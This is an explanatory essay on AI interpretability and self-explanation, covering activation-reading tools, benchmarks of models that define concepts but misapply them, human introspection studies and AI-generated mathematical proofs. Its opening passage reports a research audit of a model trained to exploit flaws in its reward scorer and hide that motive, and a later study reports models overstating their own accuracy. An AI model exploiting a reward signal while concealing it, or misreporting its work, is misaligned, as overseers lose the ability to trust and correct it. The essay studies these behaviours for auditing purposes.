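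The best evidence that NLAs are useful comes from a staged investigation. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its replies, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this. AI agents had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with an NLA could identify the motive without seeing the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. But the NLA began as a copy of this model, so some of what the verbalizer wrote about the flaws may have come from the model's training instead of the activations.

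In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) questioned whether such tools need special training. They gave an AI agent a searchable database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text around it. To interpret a new activation, the agent looked up similar ones, guessed what their texts had in common, subtracted that theme and searched again. It did better than an activation oracle at finding the main concepts in an activation, detecting a given concept and uncovering secrets. This suggests that the oracle's training had not taught it much that a search could not find. It doesn't show that activations add nothing beyond the text, because the agent still needed them.

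The most relevant comparison for explaining behaviour is *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). Its software found surprising behaviour in ordinary use and edited the prompts to see what caused it. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" affected whether it made the mistake. AI agents then judged whether claims about the effects of such edits were true. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15. The false claims were also plausible, since the software had selected them for testing. Agents with tools for reading activations, including NLAs, did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

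Denamganaï found that NLA descriptions also lose much of what is in the transcript. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts, then altered one or two claims in each to make false ones. A judge had to pick out the true account. The score is a normalized gain, as in the prediction tests, but the baseline is the judge's accuracy when it reads evidence from the wrong conversation. With the NLA's description, the judge's gain was 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. With the transcript, it was between 92 and 100 per cent. An activation oracle did no better than the NLA, with 19 per cent on Gemma, though Denamganaï asked it only to describe the text. The comparison disadvantages both tools, because the judge saw one description of one activation instead of a whole conversation. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying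 which conversation they came from, which fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state and explaining it.

A tool that reads activations could be most valuable for checking whether a planted hint caused an answer, because readers can't tell from the transcript. Denamganaï ran the two models with and without a hint to find out when it made a difference. A simple classifier could detect this from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint and did little to help the judge determine its effect. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that neither their improvements nor longer training helped. They suspect that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's classifier results suggest that the activations did contain this information, at least for hints in the two models Denamganaï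 tested, and that the verbalizer left it out.

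## Models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it

Teachers can't look inside their students' heads, so they test whether a pupil understands fractions by asking for an explanation as well as an answer. They treat a good explanation as strong evidence of understanding. Users could judge a language model the same way, without access to its activations, because anyone who knows a subject can check an explanation of it. Some people hold that a general intelligence must be able to explain itself. A more modest claim is that a model that explains a subject well probably understands it.

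### How one explanation can replace hundreds of questions

*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) defines understanding by performance alone, regardless of how an agent arrives at its answers. An agent understands a subject if its average score on questions about it reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7, and if it almost never gives a ridiculous answer.

Nobody can ask every question, so an examiner has to rely on a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a sample size that is always large enough:

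n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Suppose the examiner wants to be 95 per cent confident that the true average is no more than 0.05 below the sample average. Then n = ln(20) / 0.005, or about 600 questions.

Ruling out ridiculous answers takes many more questions. To have a 95 per cent chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, an agent must give one no more than about once in 2,000 questions. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, an examiner needs nearly 6,000 consecutive answers with no ridiculous ones. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 as a rule of thumb, which would cost $100,000 if people graded the answers at $10 each.

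An explanation can reduce the number of questions the examiner needs to ask because it gives a procedure that also applies to questions the examiner hasn't asked. Suppose half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the agent explains how it multiplies. If the explanation establishes how the agent would score on the multiplication half, only its literature score is uncertain, and an error of 0.1 there changes the overall average by 0.05. The examiner can therefore set ε to 0.1, which reduces n from about 600 to about 150.

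Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that this saving rests on two assumptions. The agent must have used the procedure it describes, and it must apply that procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers. Claude's schoolbook account of addition violates the first assumption, but that does little harm here because its actual method generally gives the same sums. Violating the second is much more serious, because if an agent states a rule correctly and then departs from it, the examiner can't infer its other answers from the rule.

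Leyton-Brown and Shoham also require an explanation to be something definite, such as a piece of code, an equation or a lookup table. They include a 2023 conversation with ChatGPT about three events. B happened during A, and C began later than A but ended before B did. The user asked whether B or C began first, which can't be determined from this information. ChatGPT answered B and gave a numbered list of reasons. When the user reminded it that events have duration, it changed its answer to C and gave reasons for that too.

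### Passing understanding on

A second reason to take explanations seriously comes from science. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. Scientists would not be satisfied with it, because they would also want to grasp why the predictions come out as they do. Following the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, Krenn and colleagues say that scientists understand a theory when they can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, a physicist can tell that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure without calculating by how much.

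They propose that a machine has shown scientific understanding if it can either recognise such consequences and use them in a new context, or transfer its understanding to a human expert.

The test that Krenn and colleagues build on the second condition is stricter than the condition itself, which seems too generous because a textbook can pass on understanding without having any. In the test, a teacher, who may be a machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions both separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart across various contexts, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. A textbook would fail because it can't answer the referee. The result depends on how searching the referee's questions are, and Krenn and colleagues accept that some cases will stay unclear.

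A system that had memorised many explanations might still pass an undemanding test. *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* (Roitblat, 2024) compares two people who pass the same bar exam, one by studying law and the other by memorising the answers. Roitblat also asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead. It said that they weigh the same, but in the same reply correctly explained that a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. Web searches found thousands of pages with the familiar version of the riddle, in which both weights are a pound, and almost none with Roitblat's version. The model had apparently repeated the answer to the familiar riddle, even though it could state the fact that made that answer wrong.

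### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured how often models explain a concept correctly and then fail to use it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked about those words, it recognised that they didn't rhyme.

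The study covered seven models and 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. Each model then had to apply the concept by classifying examples as genuine or not, generating an example that met extra constraints, and editing an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

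The table shows how often the models failed at concepts they had defined correctly. The original paper doubles the classification figures so that guessing gives an error rate of 100 per cent. This table halves them to give the actual share of wrong answers.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
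| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to question the exams developers give to models, many of them written for people. A school exam asks only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but it works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example exposes the mistake.

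To put this formally, let f be one way of interpreting a concept, with f(x) = 1 if it counts x as valid and 0 if it doesn't. Let f* be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. This inference holds only for interpretations in H. If a model can misinterpret a concept in a way that no person would, it can answer the keystone questions correctly and still get every other question wrong. The test would then have to include the 450 questions that the explanation of multiplication had replaced.

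A model that misapplies a concept could have a strange but consistent interpretation of it, or no stable interpretation. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write genuine and false examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether its own examples were genuine. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 11 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, contradicted itself in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

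A second test was harder for the reasoning models. The models wrote new questions about a concept they had just handled correctly, answered them, and graded both the answer and a version with a deliberate subtle error. In one case Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked this wrong. On average, about 31 per cent of the grades differed from the expected ones, and for o3-mini 33 per cent did. Finding a subtle error in a worked answer may be much harder than recognising one's own slant rhyme.

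### Would people do better?

The study didn't give the same tasks to people, so it can't say how much worse the models were. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes this complaint and adds that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The post's author nevertheless doubts that people would fail 20 to 30 per cent of the time, and takes the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. (Those percentages are too low. The author halved all three sets of scores, but the paper had doubled only the classification scores.)

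Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry about difficulty with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. But they chose those examples to make that point, and some of the tasks look hard for anyone. One game theory prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing), and could also require that no number appear twice. A student who understood Pareto optimality might need several attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, and some of those failures may have come from the difficulty of meeting all the constraints at once.

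Other tasks had debatable answers. For the psychological biases, models had to say whether someone posting on Reddit was, for example, assuming the worst. The majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer, and Claude disagreed with it about 31 per cent of the time. But when Claude had to write examples of the same biases, the psychologists accepted every one, which suggests that Claude could do more than recite the definitions.

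These objections weaken the figures more than the main point. They don't explain why GPT-4o wrote lines that don't rhyme and then recognised that they don't. Some models stated rules that they failed to follow on simple cases, and someone who saw only their definitions could not have known this.

### Results for newer models

All the models in that study are now old. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agree with themselves. It used a different test from the earlier benchmark. Each model produced something that depended on a concept, such as an example or an explanation, and then judged it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 at recognising its own valid examples, but only 0.13 when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of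 the above" became the right answer, and then answer it.

The models have probably improved, but comparing the two studies is risky. GPT-4o contradicted itself more than any other model in the 2025 study, yet came close to perfect agreement on several similar tests in the 2026 study. The two studies used different concepts and wording, which seems to affect the results a great deal.

A model's consistency with itself is also a poor sign of competence. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency with how often they repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, being more consistent about a concept didn't predict more mistakes about it. Much of the link between consistency and mistakes came from one test, in which a model writes a correct answer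 with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that readily approves of incomplete explanations could look consistent and still leave out a safety warning. The study is observational, so it doesn't show that consistency causes the mistakes.

Models can also be bad at noticing that they have misapplied a rule. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested leading models in invented worlds with different physical laws, including one where force equals mass times velocity. In 30 trials, a model made at least one mistake in working out or applying the law, and in 22 of those it overstated how well it had done. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking a model whether it followed its own rule is a weak check.

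*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested reasoning models on puzzles that require them to infer a rule and apply it to several new cases. The models often failed to apply the rule consistently. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 63.48 per cent. It is a fairly small open model, and the leading commercial models would probably do better. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), concludes from the wider evidence that the understanding models show in use is real but uneven, and depends on how common something is in their training data. That seems more accurate than saying that models only appear to understand.

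### Asking human authors to explain their papers

People can now use AI to produce a correct result they don't understand, much as a model can recite a definition it can't apply. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires every paper for its 2027 meeting to have a video in which one of its authors explains it. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The committee expects that such authors couldn't explain their result well or say what the natural next steps are.

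STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a video of 20 to 30 minutes on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. The author must appear on screen and give the talk personally, although AI may help with the slides and the organisation. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The committee is using explanation as a keystone. Someone who can talk for half an hour about the ideas in a proof usually understands it, and the proof itself is no longer evidence that the author understands it. But an author could learn a script that an AI model wrote, like Roitblat's lawyer who memorised the answers. Nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step is necessary or what would happen if an assumption failed. A live talk followed by questions would be a better test, though hard to arrange for 1,665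 papers.

### Testing the explanation on new cases

A good explanation is weak evidence of understanding when the model could have memorised it. Many texts define a haiku or Pareto optimality, so a correct definition shows little more than recall. The evidence is stronger if the model can also answer follow-up questions that change the situation, because a memorised text is less likely to contain those answers.

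Having the model apply its explanation to new cases is an even better test, provided that someone other than the model checks the results. Ten cases will usually catch failures as common as those in the 2025 study, because a model that misclassifies 27.5 per cent of examples at random has only about a 4 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right (0.725¹⁰ ≈ 0.04). Rarer errors take more cases to rule out, and an examiner needs sixty correct answers in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent. The cases also have to resemble the ones the model will be used on, since testing it on sixty well-known haikus would reveal little about how it handles new ones.

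In some subjects, a model can avoid this problem by explaining its method as a program, which a computer then runs on every new case. The answers come from the stated procedure itself, so the model cannot state one rule and follow another, and both of Leyton-Brown and Shoham's assumptions hold. People still have to check that the program is right, but they can test it like any other software. This would work for multiplication and much of game theory, but probably not for judging whether someone on Reddit is assuming the worst.

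## Must a general intelligence be able to explain itself?

Some researchers think the ability to explain itself is not only good evidence that a system understands but also a requirement for general intelligence, however well the system does on tests. They use "a general intelligence" to mean, roughly, a system that can learn and solve many kinds of problems, including kinds its designers didn't foresee.

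The claim that a general intelligence must be able to explain itself can mean three things. A general intelligence might have to explain things about the world, such as why winter follows autumn. It might have to use explanations internally as it learns, even if nobody ever hears them. Or it might have to tell people truthfully how it reached its answers. A system could do the first two without being able to do the third.

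### Thórisson's explanation hypothesis

The most detailed argument comes from Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University. In *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), he argues that a system must generate explanations to learn about new things in general without a teacher. A household robot might, for example, notice that the kitchen light goes out whenever the washing machine starts.

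The robot has almost no knowledge of this problem, and its designers can't have listed every kind of thing it might meet. It has to build knowledge from its own actions and measurements, and much of that knowledge will be wrong at first. So its conclusions have to be hypotheses that it can revise. These hypotheses might include a loose bulb, an overloaded circuit or a person at the switch.

The robot can't test everything, so it must pick out the knowledge that is relevant to the problem. Nobody could make that selection in advance, because it depends on what the robot has just observed and what it is trying to do. Thórisson argues that choosing knowledge because the evidence makes it seem relevant is a form of abduction, or reasoning from an observation to what would best account for it. On this view, abduction and explanation are the same process.

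Some of the hypotheses will conflict, and to learn successfully, the robot has to reduce these conflicts over time by weighing the arguments for and against each hypothesis. If the light also goes out when the oven is on, that favours the overloaded circuit over the person at the switch. Thórisson calls a coherent set of such arguments an explanation. The robot therefore needs explanation both to produce hypotheses and to choose between them.

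If this is right, a general learner must be able to reason and to build models from smaller, reusable parts. It must represent causes as well as correlations, since the light and the washing machine go together whichever of them is responsible, but the robot needs to know which one to unplug. It also needs some capacity to reflect on its hypotheses, treating them as separate items it can inspect and compare, so that it can give up the idea of a loose bulb without disturbing everything else it knows about the kitchen.

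How much the argument proves depends on how strictly "explanation" is defined. Thórisson answers the objection that a system might learn without reasoning by saying that any process that ranks the options for revising knowledge is functionally equivalent to reasoning. It's hard to imagine a successful learner that would refute the hypothesis under a definition this broad. The claim could be false under a stricter definition, which requires hypotheses that are separate and represent causes. Thórisson did make the testable claim that the neural networks of 2021 explained nothing to themselves or to anyone else. They would need significant modifications to learn cumulatively, adding to their knowledge and correcting it as they went.

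The hypothesis does not support the idea that a general intelligence must report its reasoning to others. Thórisson says the hypothesis is not about explaining thoughts and actions to others, and applies it even to rabbits. In Thórisson's view, a rabbit plotting a path through a forest relies on internal explanations but doesn't need access to them for any other purpose. Eberding et al. (2024), who build on this work, also use "explanations" to mean explanations of an agent's environment, from which the agent can derive plans, and distinguish these from explanations of the system itself.

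Thórisson and co-workers came closer to discussing self-report in 2023. They argued that an explanation is good if it uncovers hidden patterns, picks out the relevant causes or exposes a wrong background assumption, and that owners need such explanations to check their systems. They also described AERA, a program that explains its own behaviour and what it has learned. AERA builds explicit causal models from experience, so it has something definite to report. This shows that one kind of design can support self-explanation, but not that every general intelligence must have that design.

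### Deutsch, and two agents that do arithmetic

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that the ability to create good explanations on any subject distinguishes a general intelligence from other programs. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them, and that nobody can simply extract it from data. A good explanation, in his view, is hard to vary. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld, but a storyteller could substitute other gods with other troubles and account for winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because its details are much harder to change, and it also implies that Australia has its winter in July.

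This is a claim about explaining the world. It doesn't require anyone to know where their guesses come from, and in the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012) Deutsch complains that nobody has a theory of how people produce them. But Deutsch seems to give some weight to a system's account of itself. In a public conversation in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked whether a future model would count as generally intelligent if it worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it had done so. Deutsch agreed that it would. A true story of that kind would be useful evidence that the model had created the idea and hadn't found it in its training text, but that doesn't make such a story a requirement for general intelligence.

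Walid Saba's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, in Communications of the ACM, comes closest to requiring self-report. Saba imagines two agents that evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). Programmers gave one a model of arithmetic, in which adding m to n means adding 1 to n m times, and multiplication is repeated addition. It can work out that 5 + 2 = 7 and that 7 + 7 + 7 = 21, and can explain what it did. The other agent learned from a vast number of examples and answers by finding the most similar one. It can also produce 21, but it can't explain why, and Saba expects it to fail on expressions unlike those it has seen. Saba concludes that an agent understands something if and only if it can explain it, and that neural networks will never be capable of high-level reasoning.

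The example is persuasive because the agent with the rules computes by the same rules it states, so when it explains arithmetic it also explains itself. The example doesn't allow for systems that have some of these abilities without the others. A pocket calculator follows rules but can't explain anything. Claude learned to add from examples but doesn't just look up the most similar sum, and it explains the school method correctly but misreports its own. A model that defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it is a counterexample to the idea that anyone who can explain something understands it.

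Saba's prediction about reasoning has also held up poorly. Saba's evidence included the failure of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, to solve a simple sliding-tile puzzle. Neural networks have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

### How well people report their own reasons

If general intelligence required truthful self-report, people would have to be good at it, since they are the one example of general intelligence that everybody accepts. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that they often aren't. In their best-known experiment, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The share choosing each pair rose from left to right, from 12 per cent to 17, 31 and 40. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody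 mentioned position, and when asked directly whether it could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when later asked for a brand of detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it. As evidence, they reported that observers given only a description of the situation tended to guess the same causes that participants gave. Researchers now make a similar comparison when they test whether a language model's explanation of its answer is more useful than an outsider's. Nisbett and Wilson denied only that people can observe the processes that lead to their judgements. They accepted that people know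 private facts about themselves, such as what they are paying attention to.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) went further and had people explain choices they hadn't made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, they showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. Many of the others justified the wrong photograph without hesitation, and one mentioned liking earrings, though the woman originally chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness.

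Critics have objected to both conclusions. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978 that the shoppers faced an unfair test. The experimenters could detect the effect of position only by comparing many people, while each shopper had made one choice, with nothing to compare it to. Smith and Miller thought psychologists should ask when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they ever do.

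Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) doubt that position was the real cause. Shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the others. A shopper who followed this rule would have been right to deny choosing by position, and the interviewers didn't ask about the rule.

The evidence from choice blindness has a similar gap. Someone holding the wrong photograph has no true reason to give for choosing it, so a false reason there doesn't prove that the reasons people give for their real choices are false. Johansson and colleagues compared the two kinds of report and found them much alike in how certain, specific and emotional they were, which at least means that a listener couldn't easily tell them apart. Better questioning also helps people detect the swap. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with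 an interviewer who guided participants through a detailed description of how they had made their choice, and the participants detected the swap 80 per cent of the time.

The timing of a self-report also matters. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can reliably report their thoughts while working on a problem, but are less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something. This resembles the difference between a model's chain of thought and its post-hoc explanation, though a model can leave things out of both.

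The critics have shown that people can sometimes report their reasons accurately, especially when given time and careful questions. This supports requiring a general intelligence to have some ability to explain its judgements under good conditions, but not to explain them reliably, since most people would fail that test. Certain language models may already meet the weaker requirement, because a few experiments have found self-reports that depend on the internal states they describe.

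Picking stockings is trivial, and people may be better at explaining deliberate work. Someone who has done a long calculation on paper can usually say what the steps were. But even careful thinkers often cannot say where an idea came from. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described having an important insight about a class of functions as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his thoughts just before seemed to have led to it. He could later prove the result and explain why it was true, but he did not know how he had found it.

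### A proof that people could use, and one they can't yet read

AI models are now in a similar position to Poincaré, with some important differences. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, where the weight might be the length of cable between towns. The paper's algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier algorithms either were very slightly slower or relied on random choices.

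In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their account of who did what. They wrote that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had then verified, simplified and clarified the work.

The AI therefore supplied the ideas that explain why the algorithm works, and people put them into a form that others could follow. Later that month, Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, adapted part of the method to produce an algorithm that needs fewer than 5.824 comparisons for each link in the network, compared with a limit of 944 in an analysis published shortly before. This suggests that the published proof gives other researchers a method they can use, as well as showing that the algorithm is fast.

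A defender of Deutsch's view can reasonably say that the model created an explanation. A proof explains its theorem even if nobody can explain how it was discovered, as Poincaré's proofs did. This answer seems right for the spanning-tree algorithm, although it is hard to tell how clear the model's own version was because the authors rewrote it.

The answer works less well for some other proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, produced with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and consists of 17.4 million lines of code, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two organisations that support Lean and its main library confirmed the result the next day, but Alpöge released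 no readable paper with it, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Buzzard's complaint makes sense because a proof can establish a result without making clear why it holds. Consider the formula for adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

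1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

One proof checks that the formula is right for n = 1, and then that it stays right whenever n increases by one:

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

This proof is completely convincing, but a reader may still wonder where the formula came from. In another proof, we write the numbers from 1 to n in a row, then again underneath in reverse order. Each column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so twice the total is n(n + 1). Both proofs are valid, but most people would say the second explains the formula better.

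*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) makes this distinction for mathematics as a whole. If a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made the actual proof important. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians want proofs they can understand and share, partly because a person who understands a proof doesn't have to take anyone else's word for it.

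This is a serious point about what mathematicians need, but it is weaker evidence of what the AI can do. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this figure was a joke and guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary. The real length was about 60,000 pages. Someone may yet extract an explanation from the code. The best general evidence comes from *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026), which measured how well large collections of Lean proofs use shortcuts. A mathematician can shorten a proof by proving a general fact once and reusing it, and the main idea often lies in such facts. The AI-written proofs achieved 31 per cent of the shortening available to them, compared with 73 per cent in the main library of human-written proofs. The gap was smaller, 55 against 86 per cent, among proofs that didn't use automatic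 tools. So AI models do organise their proofs, though less well than people do.

### Whether AI models can explain what they prove

Explaining a theorem to other people is a further skill, and the results so far are uneven. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes the First Proof project, which gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts refereed the answers for correctness and writing quality. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. But Tao also finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the most interesting ones, and seldom give the overview a reader needs to decide whether the argument is worth reading.

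For one of the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, a model could explain at least some of what the paper had not made clear. The release covered 372 results, and Aaronson wrote the day after it, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But when she asked the model Astra to state two key properties of one part of the construction, it assembled reasonable answers from claims scattered throughout the paper.

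*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Levent Doğan, who asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. Nothing in these cases supports that assumption. Developers can check proofs automatically, so proofs are easy to reward during training, but judging an explanation takes a reader. That could be why models' explanations have lagged behind their proofs, but it doesn't imply that they always will. If Deutsch is right that general intelligence requires making explanations, current models seem to meet the requirement in part of mathematics.

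It's harder to say whether these models use explanations internally in Thórisson's sense. A model looking for a proof probably proposes several approaches and abandons the ones that fail, and if it writes them down, they are separate hypotheses that it can return to and compare. That is much of what Thórisson asked for. The expectation that neural networks would need significant modifications to do this looks wrong.

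In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), Aaronson argues against Douglas Hofstadter's view that intelligence depends on self-reference. Nobody had to build self-reference into language models, he says, because their ability to talk about themselves emerged from the same training that taught them to talk about everything else. The argument also bears on Thórisson's requirement for reflection. Thórisson could accept it and say that training produced the reflection, since a system can need an ability that its engineers didn't add by hand. A reader of Aaronson's post replied that models may well be able to introspect, but that they can confabulate so easily that it's difficult to tell, and that people may be confabulating too.

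Mathematics also leaves much of Thórisson's hypothesis untested. Numbers don't cause one another, so a model can prove theorems without knowing anything about cause and effect. And a model whose weights stay fixed after training doesn't carry what it learned from one proof into the next, unless something saves the lesson and adds it to the model's input. So Thórisson could say that proving hard theorems doesn't amount to learning cumulatively in an unfamiliar world. A better test would be whether a robot could work out why a kitchen light kept failing and remember the reason in the next house.

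These results give the least support to the requirement that a general intelligence report its own process truthfully. Tao notes that human authors can help readers by describing their insights and false starts, while AI tools are "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process", especially when a company keeps the inner workings secret. Khanna, Putterman and Song could verify and publish their algorithm without knowing how Astra had arrived at it. Astra may still have been able to give an accurate account. To find out, someone would have to ask it and compare its answer with its full reasoning and its activations, as researchers have done for much simpler problems.

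Someone who still thinks a general intelligence must be able to report its reasoning truthfully can reply that Astra isn't generally intelligent. They may be right, since a system can solve mathematics problems and still have serious weaknesses elsewhere. But they would need to identify one. If their only objection is that Astra can't give a truthful account of its reasoning, they are assuming what they set out to prove, and Poincaré couldn't have given a full account of his reasoning either.

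## What explanations do to people's reliance on AI answers

People who ask an AI model for its reasons usually want to know whether to accept its answer. Their reliance on the model is calibrated if they accept its answers when they are right and reject them when they are wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

An explanation can make a person agree with an AI more often and still make their joint decisions worse. Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses with advice from an AI that is right in 60 of them:

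| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 60) | 45 | 48 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 40) | 24 | 32 |
| Total agreement with the AI | 69 | 80 |
| Correct diagnoses | 45 + 16 = 61 | 48 + 8 = 56 |

Without explanations, the doctor does slightly better than the AI alone. With them, the doctor does worse than someone who accepts everything it suggests.

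In general, if the AI is right a share p of the time, and the person follows a share a of its right answers and corrects a share r of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · r

An explanation that only persuades might make people in a yes-or-no task accept right and wrong advice more often by the same amount, d. If the AI is right a fraction p of the time, accuracy would then change by p · d − (1 − p) · d = (2p − 1) · d, which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, raising acceptance by 10 percentage points would raise accuracy by 8. So improved accuracy in an experiment may not show that explanations helped anyone judge the answers.

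### Picture puzzles and law school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with students in science and technical subjects, who were paid for each correct answer. In the first, 27 students solved RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which they had to choose which of eight images completes a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then either a written explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image areas that most affected another model. They could change their answer at each stage.

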